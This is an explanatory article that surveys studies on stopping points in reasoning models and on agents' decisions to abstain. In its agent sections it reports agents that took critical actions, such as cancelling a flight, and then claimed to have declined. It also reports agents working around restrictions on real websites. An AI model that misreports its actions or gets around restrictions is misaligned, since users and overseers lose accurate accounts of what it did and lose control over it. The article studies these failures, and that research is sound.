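The current answer can also be misleading. At 90 of the points, the researchers inserted a false correction into the chain, in a sentence that announced an error and gave a wrong answer. The model was then right only 32.2 per cent of the time when it had to answer immediately, but 93.6 per cent of the time when it could carry on thinking, almost the same as without the false correction.

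Some evidence that long thinking does harm comes from comparing different sets of chains. Suppose four chains are still running and three have the right answer. If two of those three finish, accuracy among the unfinished chains falls from 75 to 50 per cent, though no answer has changed. Zhou and colleagues found this pattern in six small models. In the 1.5B model, accuracy among unfinished chains fell by 8.3 points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens because the easier problems had dropped out of the average. The chains that kept going improved by 8.5 points.

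### How much better stopping could do

Guan and colleagues also calculated how well three ideal strategies could do using the answer key. Full thinking gave 72.3 per cent accuracy.

| Ideal strategy | Share of the full thinking budget needed to match full thinking | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Decide for each question whether to think fully or not at all | 71.4% | About 73% |
| Set a token limit for each question | 35.0% | About 76% |
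| Choose a stopping point for each chain | 14.2% | About 81% |

The order of the rows is expected, because a strategy with more freedom can always copy one with less. The last row probably benefits most from luck, because its strategy picks the best cut for each chain. The practical methods Guan and colleagues tested all fell short of the ideal for their type.

The possible gain in accuracy looks smaller in the work by Zhou and colleagues. Using the answer key to stop each chain at its best point raised accuracy from 77.3 to 79.1 per cent for the 1.5B model, and from 77.5 to 80.0 per cent for a 7B one. These chains all came from MATH-500, where Guan and colleagues also found a drop of about 2 points, so the two studies agree fairly well on that benchmark. The larger benefit was using 39 per cent fewer tokens, so on competition maths, at least, the main reason to stop early is to save computation.

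### Stopping without the answer key

A practical rule has to identify a good stopping point from the chain itself. In *TERMINATOR*, Nagle, Saydaliev and colleagues (2026) trained a small add-on network to do this. They had another model read finished chains and mark where the final answer, right or wrong, first appeared. The network then learned to predict at each token whether that point had passed. It ends the chain when most of its last ten predictions are "yes".

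A perfect version of TERMINATOR would leave accuracy unchanged, since it would stop with the answer the model was going to give anyway. In tests with two Qwen3 and two Ministral-3 models, TERMINATOR shortened reasoning chains by an average of 14 to 55 per cent, depending on the benchmark. It cut Qwen3-8B's average response time on maths problems from 32.7 to 14.1 seconds. The savings were smaller on unfamiliar material. A version trained on programming problems kept 96 per cent of the chain on science questions.

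Nguyen and colleagues compared ten early-exit methods on five models and eight benchmarks. The models were Gemma 4 E4B, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3.5-4B, Qwen3.5-9B and R1-Qwen3-8B. The table gives some of the results for R1-Qwen3-8B in maths and science.

| Method | What makes it stop | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full thinking | The model ends the chain itself | 74.9% |
| PUMA | Repetitive steps and a stable answer | 72.0% |
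| DEER | Confidence in a trial answer | 71.5% |
| Answer Convergence | Agreement between trial answers | 70.5% |
| Thought Calibration | A network that reads the model's internal state | 55.3% |
| No thinking | The model answers at once | 29.7% |
| TERMINATOR, retrained | A network that reads the model's internal state | 28.6% |

The last result isn't a fair test of the original TERMINATOR, because Nguyen and colleagues retrained it on maths alone and marked the exit points differently. The result still shows how much a learned stopping rule can depend on its training.

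Most methods lost accuracy mainly by stopping before the model had reached a reliable answer. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (Min, Vaccarino and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case, in which the average accuracy of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking fell from 81.7 to 23.2 per cent when it was stopped as soon as successive trial answers agreed. Two early guesses can easily agree because the model hasn't yet reached the difficult part of the problem.

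PUMA waits until the steps in a model's chain of reasoning become repetitive and only then compares trial answers. It used 26.2 per cent fewer tokens across five models without losing accuracy. In the comparison by Nguyen and colleagues, however, Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy in maths and science fell from 80.2 to 65.1 per cent with PUMA.

Stopping partway can be worse than not thinking. On questions that test for false beliefs and invented facts, Qwen3.5-4B scored 56.9 per cent with full thinking, 52.4 with none and 46.5 when DEER set the stopping point.

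Checking whether to stop also uses tokens. Min and colleagues report that Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B used more than four times as many tokens on science questions with DEER as with full thinking, because it kept producing trial answers. This is a computing version of economists' worry about deciding how long to decide.

Some models keep reasoning after software forces them to stop. Nguyen and colleagues searched the answers that followed forced exits for signs of further reasoning, such as "wait" or "hmm". They found them in nearly half of Qwen3.5-4B's answers after the earliest exits, but in almost none of gpt-oss-20b's. Counting such words is a rough method, but the results suggest that cutting a chain of thought short may only move the reasoning into the answer.

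### Whether agents know when not to act

A reasoning model that stops at the wrong moment gives a wrong answer or wastes tokens. An AI agent, which uses software tools to carry out tasks, can also do damage. Abstention is an agent's decision not to act, or to stop acting, because the task cannot or should not be done.

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 263 pairs of tasks to test whether agents abstain when they should. The two tasks in a pair are almost identical, but the agent should complete one and either decline the other or ask for clarification about it. In one example, the agent has to write a briefing from a document after confirming that it is the approved 2024 version. In the task it should not complete, the file is labelled 2024 but the official register lists 2025.

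An agent passes a pair only if it gets both tasks right. One that always acts scores zero, as does one that always refuses, and one that decides at random can't expect more than 25 per cent. The 17 models were:

- GPT-4o, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5;
- Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7;
- Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro;
- GLM-5, GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi K2.5, MiniMax M2.5 and two DeepSeek models (V3.2 and V4 Pro).

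Scores ranged from 33.0 per cent for GPT-4o to 59.5 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4 per cent. On average, the models correctly handled 80.6 per cent of the tasks they should do, but only 59.1 per cent of those they should decline. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that did better on the tasks it should decline. Gemini 3 Flash had the widest gap, with 91.7 per cent on tasks it should do and 43.6 per cent on those it should decline.

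Agents found it easiest to decline when they lacked a necessary tool and hardest when two pieces of evidence conflicted. They were no more careful on tasks that involved an action, such as sending money or deleting a file, than on tasks that only asked for information. They declined correctly on 58.5 per cent of the action tasks and 61.8 per cent of the information tasks. An agent that weighed the consequences should have demanded more certainty before acting, because a mistake would change something in the world.

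When given contradictory instructions for cancelling and rebooking a flight, seven of the models cancelled the flight before detecting the contradiction. In 2.6 per cent of the runs where the agent should have abstained, it took the critical action and then told the user that it had declined.

The test also counted as failures another 17.8 per cent of those runs, in which the agent took no critical action but never made clear that it was declining. That is a problem for a user waiting for a result, but a much smaller one than an unwanted bank transfer.

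### Tasks with a missing tool

Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, studied tasks that are impossible because the agent lacks a tool. They had three leading models complete ordinary tasks, noted which tools all three had used, and took those tools away. Human checkers reviewed 283 of the 1,036 resulting tasks and confirmed that 94.7 per cent were impossible.

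The researchers told each agent to decide before starting whether the task was feasible, and to stop if it wasn't. The nine models were GPT-5.5, GPT-OSS-120B, two versions of DeepSeek-V4 and five of Qwen3.5. GPT-5.5 wrongly carried on with 23.5 per cent of the impossible tasks and Qwen3.5-9B with 73.9 per cent. Carrying on used two to five times as many tokens as stopping.

Models carried on with far fewer impossible tasks when one model planned the task and listed what it needed, and another carried out the plan. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B carried on with 57.8 per cent of the impossible tasks when it worked alone, but let through only 2.6 per cent as the planner for GPT-OSS-120B.

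This suggests that the model could spot most of the missing tools once it had to list what the task needed. However, a planner that rejected every task would score zero, the best possible result on this measure. A low rate is good only if the planner also accepts the tasks that can be done, which is why the pairs in AgentAbstain are useful.

### Searching on after the results are useless

The clearest evidence on why agents fail to stop comes from *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026), which recorded agents' judgements separately from their actions. The agents were given general-knowledge questions, a search tool and up to eight actions. On some questions the tool returned only irrelevant text. On others it worked normally, broke down partway or recovered after one to three failures, so always giving up at once was a bad policy.

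After each search, the researchers asked the agent whether the result was useful. They asked in a separate copy of the conversation, so the question couldn't influence what the agent did next. The agents were Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Search-R1, a model trained specifically to search.

Where the researchers recorded the agents' judgements, the agents called 97 to 100 per cent of a failing tool's results useless. Yet after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents stopped and answered on at most 7 per cent of questions. Qwen3-8B did so on one question out of 292. On the other questions, these five kept searching until they ran out of actions.

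The models would have done better to stop and answer from memory. When the researchers made Claude Haiku 4.5 answer after five useless results, it was right on 114 of 284 questions. Left to itself, it answered only one of them. The three smallest models succeeded 15 to 17 per cent of the time when they answered at that point, and at most 7 per cent when they carried on.

Zhang and colleagues then tried several ways to make the agents stop. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly, averaged over working, failing and recovering tools.

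| Change | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.2 | 26.3 | 44.8 | 50.9 |
| Permission to answer from memory | 21.3 | 26.9 | 42.3 | 51.7 |
| Permission and a stated budget | 32.8 | 31.2 | 46.4 | 58.1 |
| Permission and a stopping rule in words | 20.6 | 26.7 | 43.9 | 52.6 |
| Enforced stopping rule | 23.7 | 32.8 | 47.4 | 57.2 |
| Stated budget and enforced rule | 37.5 | 33.7 | 47.8 | 57.8 |

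Permission to stop had little effect on its own on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. It made Qwen3-8B stop earlier, but often before it should have. When the tool would have recovered after three failures, Qwen3-8B answered 55 per cent of the questions before seeing any real results.

To test a stated budget, the researchers told the agents how many actions they had left and that an unanswered question counted as wrong. This raised scores about as much as the enforced rule did, and by more for Qwen2.5-7B. But the smaller models mostly waited until their last action to answer. When the researchers doubled the budget, these models moved their answers from the eighth action to the sixteenth. With a failing tool, they made about twice as many searches and got no more answers right.

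A written instruction to answer after five useless results in a row worked only for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B, and only partly. The three smallest models were shown a running count of their useless results, but they did not stop in response to it.

Under the enforced rule, the model judges whether each result is useful, and after five consecutive results it has judged useless, the software removes every option except answering. With a failing tool, this raised success for every model, and doubling the budget no longer changed when the models stopped. The rule resembles the line of code that would shut down a paperclip agent at 95 per cent confidence, and it works because these agents can't edit the software that runs them.

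The researchers set the limit at five using practice questions from the same environment, where no tool recovered after more than three failures in a row. In a search like the one through the eight desk drawers, each failure makes the next drawer more promising, so a fixed limit of five could stop the agent just before it succeeded.

### Working around a restriction

Outside these controlled tests, an agent may meet an obstacle that somebody put there on purpose. In October 2026, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, a report on cases in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

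These are individual examples, so they don't show how often agents work around a restriction instead of stopping. They are still more worrying than the failures in the search experiment, where an agent that carries on loses a few tokens and a correct answer. An agent that treats a restriction as another obstacle can do things nobody authorised.

### Why agents carry on

Agents sometimes fail to stop because they lack information. In some AgentAbstain tasks, the agent can discover the reason to stop only while working. In about a quarter of the failures on these tasks, the agent had not yet found that reason.

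In the other 74 per cent, the reason had already appeared in the result of a tool call and the agent went ahead anyway. The agent may not have understood the reason, since an agent can read "2024" in one place and "2025" in another without comparing them. The high failure rate on conflicting evidence suggests that this happens often.

The search experiment rules out that explanation for its own agents, because they had explicitly called the results useless. Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the agents expected further searching to pay off. Some did, but Llama-3.1-8B answered at only 32 of the 595 points where its own estimates favoured answering. These agents had made the relevant judgement but did not act on it, even though stopping would have taken less effort than continuing.

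Training that rewards finishing could produce this habit. If a training task gives an agent 1 point for success and nothing for failing or stopping, carrying on is the better choice whenever there is any chance of success, even one in a million. The same is true for a paperclip agent that loses nothing by checking. If the agent earned 0.1 points for correctly reporting that it was stuck, it should carry on only when its chance of success was above 10 per cent.

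The evidence for this explanation is indirect. Cheng and colleagues found that larger Qwen3.5 models were better at recognising impossible tasks, while the largest Llama 3.1 model was worse than a smaller one. They conclude that each family's training probably matters more than size, and suggest that Llama's training may have rewarded staying engaged over refusing.

Liu and colleagues found a similar split. From one generation to the next, Claude and Gemini models became better at abstaining, by 13 and 22 points, while GPT-5 and DeepSeek models became better at acting and worse at abstaining. So greater ability doesn't have to make an agent worse at stopping. But none of these studies trained the same model in two ways and compared the results, which would be necessary to show that the reward is the cause.

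Newer models may behave differently. Claude Sonnet 5 was the only agent in the search experiment whose stopping depended partly on the evidence without prompting, and developers have since released stronger models than any in these tests.

### What the tests leave out

The agent should decline almost all of these tasks because they are impossible, contradictory or unauthorised. None of them requires it to weigh a precisely known chance of one in a million against a known prize. The search experiment comes closest, but its agents didn't know how likely the tool was to recover.

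The tests are also far too small to measure such chances. An agent that made no mistakes on 263 tasks could still have an error rate of about 1 per cent. If all 16 answers a model gives at some point in its chain of thought are correct, its true error rate there could still be as high as 17 per cent.

Researchers could test how an agent responds to tiny chances by giving it the parent's search for the ring and stating the chance that each look succeeds and what it costs. They could then make the prize a thousand times larger. An agent that maximises expected value would take ten more looks, while one that ignores chances below a fixed threshold would stop where it did before.
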